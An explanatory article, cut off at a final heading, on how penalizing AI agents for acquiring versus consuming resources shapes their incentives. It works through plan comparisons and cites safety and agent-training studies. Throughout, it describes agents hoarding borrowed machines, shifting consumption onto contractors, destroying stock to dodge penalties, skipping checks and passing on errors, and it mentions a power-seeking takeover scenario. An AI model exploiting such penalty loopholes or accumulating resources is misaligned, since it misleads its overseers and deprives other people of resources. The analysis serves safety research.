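# Penalizing resource acquisition versus resource consumption in AI agents

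## What is the difference between acquiring a resource and consuming it?

A resource penalty is a term that a designer subtracts from an AI agent's reward in proportion to the resources the agent acquires, holds or uses up. AI safety researchers study such penalties because an agent rewarded only for its task has no reason to conserve anything else. In this literature, a resource is anything that allows an agent to do more, including machines, energy, money, computing power and time. The designer can penalize the agent for what it gains control of or for what it uses up, and the two often differ. Someone who borrows a ladder acquires it without using anything up, while someone who burns logs they already had consumes a resource without acquiring one.

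*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), an early survey of how machine learning systems can cause accidents, describes a fictional office-cleaning robot that illustrates problems with both acquiring and consuming resources. In one example, the robot carries a bucket of water into a room full of sensitive electronics. It never uses the water there and never meant to, but its designers would still prefer that it had left the bucket outside, because it could easily do damage with it. In another, a designer notices that a robot that cleans well also uses a lot of bleach, and so rewards it for the rate at which it uses bleach. The robot may then use more than it needs, or pour the bleach down the drain.

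The bucket case raises a worry about what the robot holds, and the bleach case about what it uses up. The designer in the bleach case rewarded consumption instead of penalizing it, so the case is not evidence of how an agent behaves under a penalty. It does show how little useful work an agent may do with what it consumes. A penalty on consumption would not affect the robot with the bucket, since all the water is still there at the end of the day. A penalty on acquisition would not apply to the bleach if the robot already had the bottle at the start.

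### Agents, rewards and penalty weights

Most work on these penalties uses the vocabulary of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from a numerical score. An agent is a system that observes the state of its surroundings and chooses actions according to a rule called its policy. At each time step, the agent takes an action, the state changes, and the agent receives a number called its reward. One of the available actions is usually a no-op, which means doing nothing for one step. *Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023), a review of proposals for agents that change the world as little as possible, gives the standard formal version, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a rule for how actions change states, and a discount factor.

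The discount factor, γ, is a number between 0 and 1 by which each later step's reward counts for less. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 that arrives three steps from now counts as 7.29. An agent with a resource penalty tries to make the following total as large as possible:

total = Σ γᵗ (rₜ − λpₜ)

Here rₜ is the task reward at step t, pₜ is the quantity that the penalty counts at that step, and λ is the penalty weight, the reward the agent loses per unit counted. Suppose finishing a job gives a reward of 50 and the only plan uses 20 units of some resource. Ignoring discounting, the agent nets 30 with a weight of 1 but −10 with a weight of 3, in which case it does better to take the no-op and leave the job undone.

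Armstrong and Levinstein's *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (2017) writes the same idea as U = u − μR, where u is the agent's goal, R is a penalty for having a large impact and μ is the weight. It adds that u should have an upper bound that the agent can approach without much difficulty, while R should have none. Otherwise the agent could accept an enormous penalty in exchange for an even larger gain on its task. This condition matters for resource penalties too.

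Formulas of this kind specify which behaviour would score best, but not how to produce an agent that pursues the score. *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (2022) treats producing such an agent as the harder part of the problem.

### Stocks, flows and the ledger

A stock is the amount of a resource that an agent controls at a given moment, such as 10 machines at noon. A flow is an amount gained or used up over a period, such as 30 units of energy an hour. Because their units differ, a stock and a flow can't be added, but dividing a stock by a flow gives a length of time. *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) provides an example as part of a different argument. Sunlight delivers on the order of 10⁷ joules a day to a square metre of land, which is a flow. Plants and other biomass hold on the order of 10⁸ joules per average square metre,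 which is a stock equal to about ten days of that flow.

A simple ledger connects the two. For any one resource, over any one time step:

next stock = present stock + acquired − returned − consumed

If Kₜ is the amount of a resource that an agent controls at time t, then Kₜ₊₁ = Kₜ + Aₜ − Bₜ − Cₜ. The acquired amount, A, is everything that comes under the agent's control, including what it makes for itself. The returned amount, B, is everything that passes into someone else's control, whether the agent gives it back, sells it or pays it out. The consumed amount, C, is what the agent uses in a way that leaves less of the resource for anyone.

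The United Nations' *SEEA Central Framework* (2012) uses nearly the same layout to account for forests, fish and minerals. Each account starts with an opening stock, lists additions and reductions, and ends with a closing stock. When an asset changes hands, accountants record an addition for the new holder and a matching reduction for the old one, even if the new holder seized it without paying. Depletion, by contrast, is the physical using up of a resource, which limits what anyone can extract later. Across all holders' accounts, transfers cancel out, leaving consumption and anything newly grown, found or made.

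The accountants also count waste. They record fish that a crew catches and throws away as extracted, just like fish that reach the market. By the same reasoning, the bleach that went down the drain counts as consumed, even though it cleaned nothing.

Spending money transfers it to someone else, although the word "spend" can suggest that the money is used up. When an agent pays 100 dollars for electricity, the supplier receives the dollars and the agent consumes the electricity.

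A single act can also acquire one resource while consuming another. Benson-Tilsen and Soares illustrate their argument with a toy world, the Bit Universe, which consists of regions filled with bits. The agent can burn a bit to gain one unit of energy, which leaves that bit permanently disordered. The agent then has more energy but fewer usable bits, and a designer who tracks only one of these resources will miss the change in the other.

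Planning software has long used ledgers like these. *TALplanner in the Third International Planning Competition* (Kvarnström and Magnusson, 2011) describes a program that searches for sequences of actions leading to a goal. The program tracks each resource at every time point, recording the initial amount, the amounts that actions consume, produce and borrow, and the amount still available, which must stay between a minimum and a maximum. Borrowed units are returned automatically when the borrowing interval ends. An action can borrow units exclusively, so that no other action can use them in the meantime, or it can share them. Users can also add a rule that caps consumption per time step. This cap is a hard limit, whereas a penalty discourages consumption but leaves the choice to the agent.

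### Machines, energy and time

Whether using a resource also consumes it depends on the resource. A machine is durable, so after an hour's work it is still there, apart from some wear. Energy is depletable, because a unit that an agent uses is gone for good. The handbook *Operations & Supply Chain Management* (2025) makes this distinction for scheduling problems. The capacity of a "renewable" resource, such as a factory machine, is available again in each period, while a "non-renewable" resource is available only once for the whole planning horizon. *Online Resource Allocation for Reusable Resources* (2022), which studies how to assign limited inventories to customers as they arrive, notes that the inventory of a non-reusable resource can only fall. The number of reusable units in use rises and falls, since each unit becomes available again after a period of use.

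In the economist Nicholas Georgescu-Roegen's model of production, which *Two halves don't make a whole* (2025) revises, land, machines and labour are "funds", which act on a flow of materials without becoming part of the product and can stand idle. This matters for resource penalties because an idle machine consumes nothing, yet only its holder can use it. Berkshire Publishing Group's *Natural Capital* (2012) adds that people can choose how quickly to deplete a fuel by burning it, whereas a forest is not used up by regulating the flow of water.

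Tools and materials also replace each other only up to a point. Daly observes in *Not Production, Not Consumption, but Transformation* that you cannot bake the same cake with half the flour by doubling the cooks and enlarging the oven, though he allows a small exception for recovering waste such as scraps and sawdust. There seems to be more room to save energy than flour, since a better oven may lose less heat, so an agent can sometimes lower its energy consumption by acquiring better equipment. This is a large part of why penalizing acquisition and penalizing consumption can favor opposite choices.

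Time is neither durable nor depletable in the usual sense. An hour passes whether or not the agent uses it, and the agent cannot save it for later. The agent can only use its hours well or badly before a deadline. The same applies to machine time, since ten machines that sit idle all morning cannot do the work of twenty in the afternoon.

A number alone in a computer model does not show whether the resource it measures is renewable or consumable. *Engineering Benchmarks for Planning* (2011) gives a mobile phone's keyboard as an example of a renewable resource, since several applications can use it to enter data. The planning language behind those benchmarks represents both types as plain numbers, so the modeller has to write the release in by hand, for instance by raising a counter when a connection starts and lowering it when the connection ends. A penalty based only on the available amount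 has the same problem, because that amount could fall when the agent has used up the resource, lent it out or given it away.

### What designers hope to limit

The simplest reason for a resource penalty is cost. Somebody pays for the electricity, the hired machines and the bleach, and a reward for clean floors does not account for these expenses.

Designers also want to protect other people. Amodei and colleagues treat avoiding side effects as a stand-in for avoiding harm to others' interests, and they note that a side effect everyone likes need not be avoided. An agent can harm people by holding resources as well as by using them. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), describes an extreme case in which an agent takes nearly all available resources, leaving almost none for people whatever it does with them. Turner imagines a superintelligent theorem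 prover that turns the planet into computing hardware to be as sure as possible of settling one conjecture.

The remaining worry is capacity, meaning what an agent could do with the things it has, as in the bucket of water example. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a work on legal liability for AI agents, argues that any agent with goals needs resources, and that computing power is special because its usefulness does not level off as food's does for a person. More computing power lets an AI agent run larger swarms, with more reasoning steps and more memory. Some researchers have tried to measure capacity directly, through quantities such as empowerment (roughly, how much control an agent's actions give it over its future state) or attainable utility (the most value it could obtain for a given goal from its present position). Counting resources is cruder but far easier.

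People disagree about how much a designer should fear accumulation. Benson-Tilsen and Soares offer a formal argument that the fear is reasonable. In their model, extra resources never hurt, because they only add to the agent's options and the agent can always leave them unused. An agent that maximizes its utility will therefore take useful resources from a region it is indifferent to whenever doing so causes no lasting loss and makes a better outcome possible elsewhere. Even an agent with a mild preference about that region will take them if the gain elsewhere is larger. The starkest case is the Bit Universe, where each region contains m bits. If at least m bits outside the region the agent is indifferent to start at 0, every optimal strategy burns all of that region's bits or all but one.

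The argument assumes that an agent loses nothing by holding resources. A resource penalty makes that assumption false, but the same logic implies that the penalty must outweigh what the resources are worth to the agent. Benson-Tilsen and Soares also concede that their agent is a perfect maximizer and that real algorithms may not find the strategies it would. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) is more sceptical about the general claim. It accepts that computation, energy, money and tools can widen what a system is able to do, but argues that more is not automatically better and that capability alone does not show that all systems tend to accumulate resources. It also warns that the number of copies of an AI system is a poor measure of what they can do together, since copies still need energy, permissions and coordination. A penalty that counts machines has a similar problem, because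 ninety machines without power add very little to an agent's capacity.

Naiff and Goel find low-impact designs appealing because "do little else" may be an easier objective to give an agent than the full range of human values. A count of machines or energy units is about as easy to specify as such objectives get, but choosing what to count is difficult.

### One job, three plans

For example, an agent might have 10 machines and 200 units of energy, and need to complete 100 units of work within 5 hours. Its accounts cover 10 hours, so they include anything it still holds after the job. In ordinary mode, a machine does 1 unit of work an hour and uses 1 unit of energy. In fast mode, it does 2 units of work an hour and uses 3 units of energy, which is 50% more energy per unit of work. The agent's 10 machines would take 10 hours in ordinary mode, so only half the work would be done by the deadline.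 To finish on time, the agent has to run its machines faster or get more of them.

Under the FAST plan, the agent takes nothing from anyone and runs its own machines in fast mode for 5 hours. The machines complete 10 × 2 × 5 = 100 units of work and burn 10 × 3 × 5 = 150 units of energy.

Under BORROW, the agent takes 90 more ordinary machines at the start, runs all 100 for an hour, and returns the 90. The job uses 100 units of energy.

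Under KEEP, the agent takes 90 machines of a more efficient type. Each does 1 unit of work an hour, using half a unit of energy. Together with the original 10, they finish in an hour and use 90 × 0.5 + 10 × 1 = 55 units of energy. The agent keeps the 90 machines.

In every plan, the energy comes from the agent's own store, and the machines do not wear out. A machine-hour in the table is one acquired machine held for one hour, whether or not it is running.

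| Quantity over the 10-hour window | FAST | BORROW | KEEP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines acquired | 0 | 90 | 90 |
| Machines returned | 0 | 90 | 0 |
| Acquired machines still held at hour 10 | 0 | 0 | 90 |
| Machine-hours of holding | 0 | 90 | 900 |
| Energy consumed | 150 | 100 | 55 |
| Energy left | 50 | 100 | 145 |
| Hours until the job is done | 5 | 1 | 1 |

No plan is lowest on every measure. FAST takes no machines but uses nearly three times as much energy as KEEP, which uses less only because it takes 90 machines and keeps them. BORROW takes as many machines as KEEP but ends with as few as FAST. The rows can't be added into a neutral total, because machines, machine-hours and energy are measured in different units and the designer has to judge how to convert between them.

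KEEP, the plan that consumes the least, also leaves the agent able to do by far the most work afterwards. After FAST, the agent has 5 hours, 10 machines and 50 units of energy, enough for 50 more units of work before the window closes. After BORROW, it has 9 hours and 100 units of energy, and could do 95 units of work by using fast mode for 5 of its 90 available machine-hours. After KEEP, it has 145 units of energy, which would yield 290 units of work in efficient machines.

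## What does a penalty on consumption make an agent do?

A penalty on consumption subtracts λ times the amount the agent consumes at each step and leaves the rest of the ledger alone:

total = Σ γᵗ (rₜ − λCₜ)

In the example with three plans, the consumed resource is energy. All three plans finish the job, so the task reward is the same for each. The scores below use a reward of 50 and no discounting.

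| Plan | Energy consumed | Score at λ = 0.2 | Score at λ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| KEEP | 55 | 39 | 28 |
| BORROW | 100 | 30 | 10 |
| FAST | 150 | 20 | −10 |

At any positive weight λ, KEEP ranks first and FAST last. At λ = 0.4, FAST scores below the no-op's 0. The penalty therefore favours KEEP, the plan in which the agent takes 90 machines and never gives them back.

This happens because, in the ledger, anything the agent doesn't consume stays in its stock until the agent returns it, and this penalty gives it no reason to return anything. KEEP leaves the agent with 145 units of energy as well as 100 machines.

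Some plans outside the original three score higher still. If the agent took 100 efficient machines and left its own 10 idle, it would burn 50 units in an hour. Running only 20 efficient machines for the full 5 hours would also burn 50. Without discounting, the two plans score the same. With γ at 0.9 an hour and λ at 0.2, the plan with 100 machines scores 40 and the plan with 20 scores about 24.6, mostly because the smaller fleet earns its reward four hours later. Under a consumption penalty, an agent that discounts future rewards therefore has a reason to take five times as many machines as the job requires.

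### Investing to save

So far the agent could take the efficient machines. Suppose instead that it has to build them, which uses 100 units of energy. The first job then uses 155 units in total, compared with 100 for BORROW, but each later job uses 55 instead of 100. Building has used 210 units after two jobs and 265 after three, compared with 200 and 300 for BORROW. Building therefore uses less energy in total from the third job on, provided that someone tops up the agent's energy store, which holds only 200 units.

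An investment that consumes F units and saves s units per job reduces total consumption once the number of jobs exceeds F/s, here 100/45 or about 2.2. Discounting raises that threshold. With a discount factor of 0.9 per job, the agent still recovers the 100 units by the third job, but at 0.7 it needs a fourth. Below 0.55 it never recovers them, because even an endless series of discounted savings totals less than 100 units. An agent that expects a thousand jobs and does not discount would consume up to 45,000 units on construction to save 45 per job. A designer who tests the agent only on single jobs would not see it build anything.

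Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing LLMs as Agents*, prove a similar trade-off for language-model agents, which work through a task in steps and can use outside tools. They hold the model fixed and count the model calls, tokens (the word fragments the model reads and writes), memory operations and checks that the software around it uses. They count capacity separately: the model can take in at most C blocks of information at once, and the software can store S more.

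One of their theorems concerns a computation with two chains of n steps, in which the second chain reuses the results of the first in a scrambled order. The agent must recompute any result that is neither in view nor in storage. The minimum number of calls is n²/(C+S) + n, up to a constant factor. For n = 1,024, raising the total capacity C+S from 32 blocks to 1,024 lowers this expression from 33,792 to 2,048. If a designer penalizes calls but not storage, the agent does best by acquiring storage. The benefit levels off, though, because no amount of storage brings the number of calls much below n. The machine example has a similar floor, because even a fleet of only efficient machines burns 50 units.

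### Idle stock and upkeep

After the job is done, the 90 machines in KEEP sit idle for nine hours. The agent incurs no penalty for these 810 idle machine-hours, even though nobody else can use the machines during that time.

Upkeep can reverse this ranking. If an idle machine draws h units of energy an hour, KEEP uses an extra 810h units compared with BORROW. (The agent's original 10 machines idle equally long under both, so they cancel out.) KEEP's lead over BORROW is 45 units, which disappears once h exceeds about 0.056, only a ninth of what an efficient machine draws at work.

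The agent can avoid upkeep by returning the machines after the first hour, which is what a designer worried about hoarding would want. But it can also switch them off and keep them without penalty. Leaky storage has a similar effect to upkeep. If a battery loses charge and the designer counts the loss as consumption, the agent has a reason not to fill it too early. In both cases, the penalty for holding an asset depends on the asset's physical properties. The agent can still accumulate assets that need no upkeep, such as access rights, without penalty.

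### Whose consumption counts?

The designer also has to decide whose energy use belongs in C. Suppose a contractor offers to do the job in fast mode with its own machines and energy. The contractor uses 150 units and the agent uses none. With λ at 0.2, the agent scores 50, better than the 39 it gets from KEEP, even though the job now uses nearly three times as much energy. Leaving the contractor's energy out of C rewards the agent for shifting its energy use to someone else.

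The same problem arises with suppliers. If the owner of the 90 efficient machines has to use 100 units to build replacements, KEEP consumes 155 units in total for a single job, slightly more than FAST, but the agent's meter still shows 55.

Some designers of language-model agents now penalize the agent for resources used by the work it delegates. *ToolOrchestra* (Su, Diao and colleagues, 2025) trained a small model to coordinate tools and other models, some much larger than itself. The reward subtracts the money and clock time spent on the whole attempt, with each model's tokens converted into dollars at commercial prices. If the reward had counted only the small model's own tokens, that model could have passed every hard question to the most expensive model available with almost no penalty. *MemPilot* (2026), a system that manages an agent's memory, likewise penalizes the use of both the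 coordinating model and the outside models it calls.

An operating system can enforce this kind of boundary. *Taming AI Agents with seL4* (Alhindi, 2026) describes a design in which tools have no processor time of their own and run on the time budget of whichever agent calls them. An agent that floods a shared tool with requests uses up its own time, and the other agents still get their turn.

A boundary can also be too wide. If the designer penalized the agent for all the energy used in the building, it could raise its score by switching off other people's machines. Amodei and colleagues describe a related problem, in which an agent penalized for every change from an initial state would resist changes made by others. To avoid this, the designer has to estimate how much consumption the agent causes, compared with what would have happened without it.

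Consumption can also shift within an agent. Some language models write their reasoning in a separate block before they answer, so a designer might penalize only the tokens in that block. In *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained models with the block closed and rewarded them for correct answers. In the largest model, with 8 billion parameters, visible answers grew from 2,700 to 7,200 tokens and came to resemble the reasoning the model would normally have written in the block. The researchers applied no length penalty, so the result doesn't show an agent evading one, but it does show that a penalty on the block alone could miss a lot of reasoning. Use of the user's time is even harder to measure. An agent penalized for web searches could ask the user to look things up instead.

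The effect of a consumption penalty also depends on whether it measures cost or the number of tool calls. A tool call usually starts a new turn, in which the model reads its whole context again. *System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses* (2026) reports that, at similar context sizes, runs with more tool calls cost between 1.6 and 26 times as much. An agent that issues several calls together re-reads the context only once for all of them. A penalty on cost rewards the agent for grouping calls this way, which a penalty on the number of calls does not.

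A penalty on elapsed time works differently, because agents can work in parallel. *Learning Latency-Aware Orchestration for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that delay depends on the critical path, the longest chain of steps that have to wait for one another. Extra machines can shorten that path while adding to the bill. The penalty would count 5 hours for FAST and 1 hour for each of the other two plans, so it would directly reward the agent for taking more machines.

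### Length, tool-call and cost penalties in language models

Many penalties in language model training apply only when an attempt succeeds. *Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) gives the usual formula for penalizing reasoning length: a correct answer scores 1 minus a small weight times its length, and a wrong answer scores 0. *xRouter* (2025), a system that chooses which models handle a request, multiplies success (0 or 1) by K − λC, where K is a fixed bonus and C is the total cost of all the models it calls.

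Applying the penalty only to successes changes what the agent does when success is uncertain. Suppose a plan has a 30% chance of earning a reward of 50 and consumes 100 units, with λ at 0.2. Under plain subtraction, its expected score is 0.3 × 50 − 20 = −5, so the agent chooses the no-op. With the success-only penalty, the expected score is 0.3 × (50 − 20) = 9, so the agent makes the attempt. But failed attempts then go unpenalized, however much they consume.

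*CARE-PO* (Ye, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tested a more elaborate penalty on tool calls in three sizes of the language model Qwen3.5. Before training, another model estimated how many calls each task needed. The penalty counted each call as a share of that estimate, so a single call counted as a third on a three-call task but a tenth on a ten-call task. Repeated calls counted double. Evidence that the agent failed to gather also added to the penalty, so the agent could not do well merely by giving up the search.

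On GAIA, a benchmark of questions that take many steps and several tools, the 9-billion-parameter model cut its calls per question from 8.26 to 3.42 at its more economical setting. Its success rate barely changed, from 40.2% to 39.8%. The 27-billion-parameter model halved its calls, and its success rate rose from 51.3% to 57.4%.

Before training, 83% of a sample of 221 attempts contained at least one call that the agent could have dropped or merged with another. More than half of the 9-billion-parameter model's saving came from attempts that had previously hit the 20-call limit, and almost all of those attempts had ended in wrong answers. The same model did worse on benchmarks with shorter questions, where there was less to cut. Its success rate on one of them, 2Wiki, fell from 75.8% to 63.2%.

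Ye and colleagues compared their method with OTC-PO, which scores each attempt against the shortest correct attempt in the same group. That standard becomes stricter as the agent's attempts get shorter. On the HotpotQA benchmark, OTC-PO reduced the 4-billion-parameter model's tool calls from 2.89 to 0.77 per question, and the model's success rate fell from 45.2% to 30.6%. The 27-billion-parameter model eventually practically stopped using tools during training, making only 0.01 calls per attempt. *Learning When Not to Act* (2026) warns of the same outcome when designers apply strong penalties early in training, before the agent has learned when tools help.

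Some results for this family of penalties are positive. *ToolSciVer* (2026) trains a model to verify scientific claims with visual tools. When it added an OTC efficiency term, tool calls fell from 1.05 to 0.74 per example and accuracy rose by 4 to 5 points on two benchmarks. Its tests used a prompt that encouraged tool use, so the version without the penalty may have made unusually many pointless calls.

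Penalizing an agent for how much money it spends, rather than how many calls it makes, lets it save expensive tools for the cases that need them. The model that Su and colleagues trained scored 37.1% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult questions from many disciplines, compared with 35.1% for GPT-5, and was 2.5 times as efficient. The model could call GPT-5, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the cost penalty from the benefit of having several models to choose from.

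### Saving by skipping checks

A check that confirms an answer uses tokens without adding to the reward, so checks are easy to cut when tokens are penalized. Li, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Schoenfeld's Anatomy of Mathematical Reasoning by Language Models*, studied what models stop writing when training makes them more concise. They gave 100 hard mathematics problems to a 1.5-billion-parameter model and to three versions of it that other researchers had trained for efficiency, and had GPT-5 label the purpose of every sentence. One method, L1, cut average length by 75%, from 9,897 tokens to 2,437, and verification text by 85%, from 1,131 tokens to 170. Another cut them by 46% and 53%. Li and colleagues do not report accuracy for these versions, so it is unclear how many of the lost checks would have caught a mistake.

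Two other experiments come closer to answering that. In the work by Ye and colleagues, a judge model classified as necessary 21% of the calls that the 9-billion-parameter model dropped on GAIA. *Beyond the Verdict* (2026) trained an agent to judge computer code, so checking was its whole job. Under a continuous length penalty, the agent's median response shrank from 17,200 tokens to 12,900 and its median number of turns from 10 to 7. Its rate of "hack success" fell from 62.3% to 59.1%. (In programming contests, a hack is a test input that makes someone else's program fail.) For its main method, the paper switched to a penalty that applies only to long attempts that score at least 0.9, and only when at least a quarter of the attempts at the same problem share the top score.

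Checking less is sometimes the right response to a price. Zhao and colleagues analyse an agent that checks its work every k steps and, if it finds an error, goes back to the last point that passed. If a step fails with probability ε and a check costs c times as much as a step, the expected cost of n steps is

T(k) = (n/k)(k + c)(1 − ε)⁻ᵏ

Frequent checks use more resources, but infrequent ones force the agent to redo longer stretches of work. In an experiment with GPT-6 Astra, where about 5% of steps went wrong, three of the tested intervals used the fewest resources under different conditions: 4 steps when a check used as much as one step, 8 when it used four times as much, and 16 when it used sixteen times as much. The agent in this setup always checks eventually, so no errors remain, but an agent that can submit unchecked work passes its errors on to whoever uses that work.

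Another of their experiments measured that risk. GPT-6 Astra worked through chains of 16 mathematics problems, each depending on the previous answer. It solved all 70 chains when it worked step by step with checks, using 3,217 input tokens per chain. When it did a whole chain in one call, it used 1,311 input tokens per chain and got 65 final answers right. If a solved chain earns a reward of 1 and the designer penalizes only input tokens, the single call scores higher once the penalty exceeds about 0.037 per thousand tokens. A fairly small penalty is therefore enough to make an agent accept a 7% failure rate.

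Still, many checks are redundant. *Self-Verification Dilemma* (2026) uses past cases to estimate whether a recheck is likely to change anything, and suppresses those that are not. This reduced token use by up to 20.3% at comparable accuracy. The method selects checks by their expected usefulness, whereas a flat penalty on length applies equally to useful and useless checks.

### How well does the case for the penalty hold up?

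The main practical argument for penalizing consumption is that it is easy to measure. Software can log tokens and tool calls, and suppliers send bills. The designer does not have to settle what it means for an agent to control something. Consumption also often leaves less for others, since nobody else can use the energy an agent has burned.

KEEP does not refute this argument. It is the best of the three plans if the designer cares only about the energy used in the job, the efficient machines already exist, and nobody has to replace them. But it does poorly on the other worries, about depriving people of resources and about how much an agent could do. Other people lose the use of 90 machines for ten hours, and the agent finishes able to do about three times as much further work as after BORROW.

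Penalizing the agent for spending money would help in some cases. If the agent has to rent its machines, it pays for 900 machine-hours under KEEP and 90 under BORROW. BORROW is then cheaper if the rent is worth more than about 0.056 units of energy per machine-hour. This penalty goes beyond consumption in the strict sense, because payments are transfers. It still misses machines that the agent receives as a gift, borrows for free or takes without permission.

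The language-model experiments provide little evidence about hoarding. Ye and colleagues, for instance, gave their agents a fixed set of four tools (web search, page retrieval, a Python interpreter and a file reader). The agents could vary how often they used these tools, but they could not acquire anything durable that would reduce the resources needed for later work. The experiments are good evidence about waste and skipped work, but the prediction that a consumption penalty encourages accumulation rests on the arithmetic and on results like the storage theorem.

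Raising the weight λ does not solve the problem either, because KEEP's lead over BORROW is 45λ, which grows with the weight. With a task reward of 50, BORROW is worth doing only until λ reaches 0.5, while KEEP is worth doing until about 0.91. Between those values, taking the 90 machines and keeping them is the only one of the three plans that scores better than doing nothing.

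## What does a penalty on acquisition make an agent do?

Designers penalize acquisition to limit what an agent could do, whether or not it ever does it. Amodei and colleagues illustrate the concern with a robot carrying a bucket of water, and treat this as a separate aim from avoiding side effects. An acquisition penalty applies while the resources are still idle, whereas a consumption penalty applies only once the agent has used something, which is too late if the use itself does the damage. An acquisition penalty also gives some protection if the designers have misjudged the agent's plans, or if an intruder takes over the agent and everything it holds.

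The simplest version counts everything that comes under the agent's control at each step and ignores what happens to it afterwards:

total = Σ γᵗ (rₜ − λAₜ)

In the example with three plans, A counts machines. The scores below again use a task reward of 50 and no discounting.

| Plan | Machines acquired | Energy consumed | Score at λ = 0.2 | Score at λ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FAST | 0 | 150 | 50 | 50 |
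| BORROW | 90 | 100 | 32 | −4 |
| KEEP | 90 | 55 | 32 | −4 |

FAST, the plan that burns the most energy, now ranks first at any positive weight, whereas it ranked last under the consumption penalty. Adding energy to the count would change nothing, because the agent doesn't acquire any in these plans. BORROW and KEEP score the same because this version of the penalty doesn't deduct what the agent returns.

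An impatient agent may take the machines anyway. With γ at 0.9 per hour, FAST is worth 32.8 because its reward arrives four hours later than under the other plans. Taking 90 machines scores 50 − 90λ, which is higher whenever λ is below about 0.19. The designer therefore has to account for the value of speed when setting the penalty weight λ.

### What the agent already has

The penalty doesn't apply to resources the agent held at the start. If the agent had begun with 100 machines instead of 10, it could have finished the job in an hour with a penalty of 0. It would have been just as capable as an agent that started with 10 machines and acquired 90 more, incurring a penalty of 18 at λ = 0.2.

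A penalty on acquisition discourages an agent from gaining more resources but doesn't reduce what it already has. This is reasonable if the designer chose the starting stock carefully. It is less reasonable if the agent starts with broad permissions because nobody narrowed them, or if the designer adds the penalty after the agent has been running for months.

The agent can also increase its capacity without acquiring anything. If it rewrites the software on its 10 machines so that each does 10 times as much work an hour, they can do as much as 100 ordinary machines. A designer could try to count improvements as well, but would then need a common measure of what the agent can do.

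### Penalizing empowerment

Amodei and colleagues discuss one such measure, called empowerment. It is the largest possible mutual information between the agent's potential future actions and its potential future state:

empowerment = max I(actions; future state)

Mutual information, written I, is the number of bits that one quantity reveals about another. If the agent's choices don't affect the future, someone who sees the outcome learns nothing about what the agent did, so the mutual information is 0. The maximum is over all the ways the agent might choose its actions. In a fully predictable world, this maximum is log₂ n, where n is the number of different states the agent could bring about in the time allowed.

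An agent in a locked room has low empowerment, and one with a key has more because it can soon get out and affect other things. If the first agent could reach 4 different states and the second 64, their empowerment would be 2 bits and 6 bits. Researchers usually reward agents for empowerment, and such agents learn to avoid walls and pick up keys even without any other reward. The proposal is to subtract empowerment from the agent's reward instead.

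Amodei and colleagues point out that penalizing empowerment would not quite work, because empowerment measures how precisely an agent controls its surroundings more than how much it can change them. A button that cuts off power to a million homes gives an agent only one bit of empowerment, because the agent can only press it or not. But an agent has maximum empowerment if someone nearby is writing down everything it does, since each action then leaves a different trace in the world, even if the notes have no further effect.

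If an agent goes from 10 machines to 100, the increase in its empowerment depends on how it controls them. If it can switch each machine on or off separately, and each combination is a different state, its empowerment rises from 10 bits to 100. If only the number of running machines matters, there are 11 possible outcomes with 10 machines and 101 with 100, so its empowerment rises from about 3.5 bits to 6.7. If a single switch starts the whole fleet, its empowerment is 1 bit in both cases. An agent penalized for empowerment would therefore have a reason to wire all its machines to one switch, which lowers its empowerment without making the fleet less powerful.

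They also object that an agent may destroy a vase to remove the option of breaking it later. They still see some promise in the approach, because even a simple measure from information theory captures a very general notion of influence, and they suggest looking for variants that fit the purpose better.

### Destroying stock to lower the penalty

The vase problem also arises with resources, but only under some penalties. When the penalty counts acquisitions, the agent has no reason to destroy anything, because nothing it does later reduces the count. When the penalty applies to whatever the agent currently controls, destruction lowers it:

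total = Σ γᵗ (rₜ − λKₜ)

Suppose K is the agent's stored energy, measured at the end of each hour, and λ is 0.1. After KEEP, the agent has finished its job and has 145 units left, with nine hours to go. If it keeps the energy, the total penalty is 145 × 9 × 0.1 = 130.5, ignoring discounting. But if it runs its 100 machines with no work to do, it burns 55 units an hour, leaving 90 units after one hour, 35 after two and none after three. The total penalty is then only 12.5. The designer added the penalty to limit the agent's capacity, but it also gives the agent a reason to waste 145 units of energy.

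The same thing can happen with machines. If shipping 90 machines back to their owner takes an hour, but the agent can crush them on the spot, crushing them avoids a penalty of 90λ. The agent may also get rid of spare parts, backups and emergency reserves, since they count toward the stock every hour and earn nothing on most days.

A designer can remove part of this incentive by penalizing only stock above the starting level. The 145 units left after KEEP would then be exempt, because the agent began with 200. The crushed machines are harder to deal with because they are above the starting level. The designer could keep counting a machine as the agent's until someone else takes it over in working order, so that wrecking it wouldn't reduce the penalty. This is harder with fuel, because the agent is supposed to burn some of it and the designer would have to tell useful burning from waste.

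### Setting a target level

Another way to discourage destruction is to make too little cost something as well as too much. Some AI safety researchers propose objectives of this kind, which they call homeostatic, after the way living things keep their temperature and water content within a healthy range. A common form penalizes the squared distance from a target level K*:

penalty at each step = λ(Kₜ − K*)²

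An agent with a target of 10 machines would incur a penalty of 100λ an hour if it scrapped its whole fleet, so it has no reason to do so. Because the distance from the target is squared, each additional machine above the target also adds more to the penalty than the last. The first extra machine adds λ an hour, while the ninetieth adds 179λ.

A squared charge strongly favours small fleets. Suppose fast mode is unavailable and the agent has to choose between running 20 ordinary machines for five hours and running 100 for one. A linear charge on machines above the original 10 is 50 machine-hours for the small fleet and 90 for the large one, or 1.8 times as much. If the number of extra machines is squared before multiplying by hours, the charges are 500 and 8,100, so the large fleet's charge is about 16 times the small fleet's.

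A target's weakness is that the agent will acquire resources to reach it. If the target for stored energy is 200 units, an agent that finishes KEEP with 145 has a reason to take 55 more from somebody else, even though its job is done. If the designer sets the machine target at 100 because some future job might require that many, the agent will try to get 90 machines immediately. It also has a reason to guard its stock against anyone who might take some. A target range with no penalty inside it reduces the constant topping up, but not the incentive to acquire more when the agent is below the range.

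Proponents of homeostatic objectives set targets mostly for needs that must be met all the time. For resources that an agent can store, they favour diminishing returns, where each additional unit is worth less than the one before, which weakens the incentive to accumulate. But under diminishing returns alone, an extra machine never makes the agent worse off, so an agent that can take one without giving anything up has no reason to refuse it.

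### Whose holdings count?

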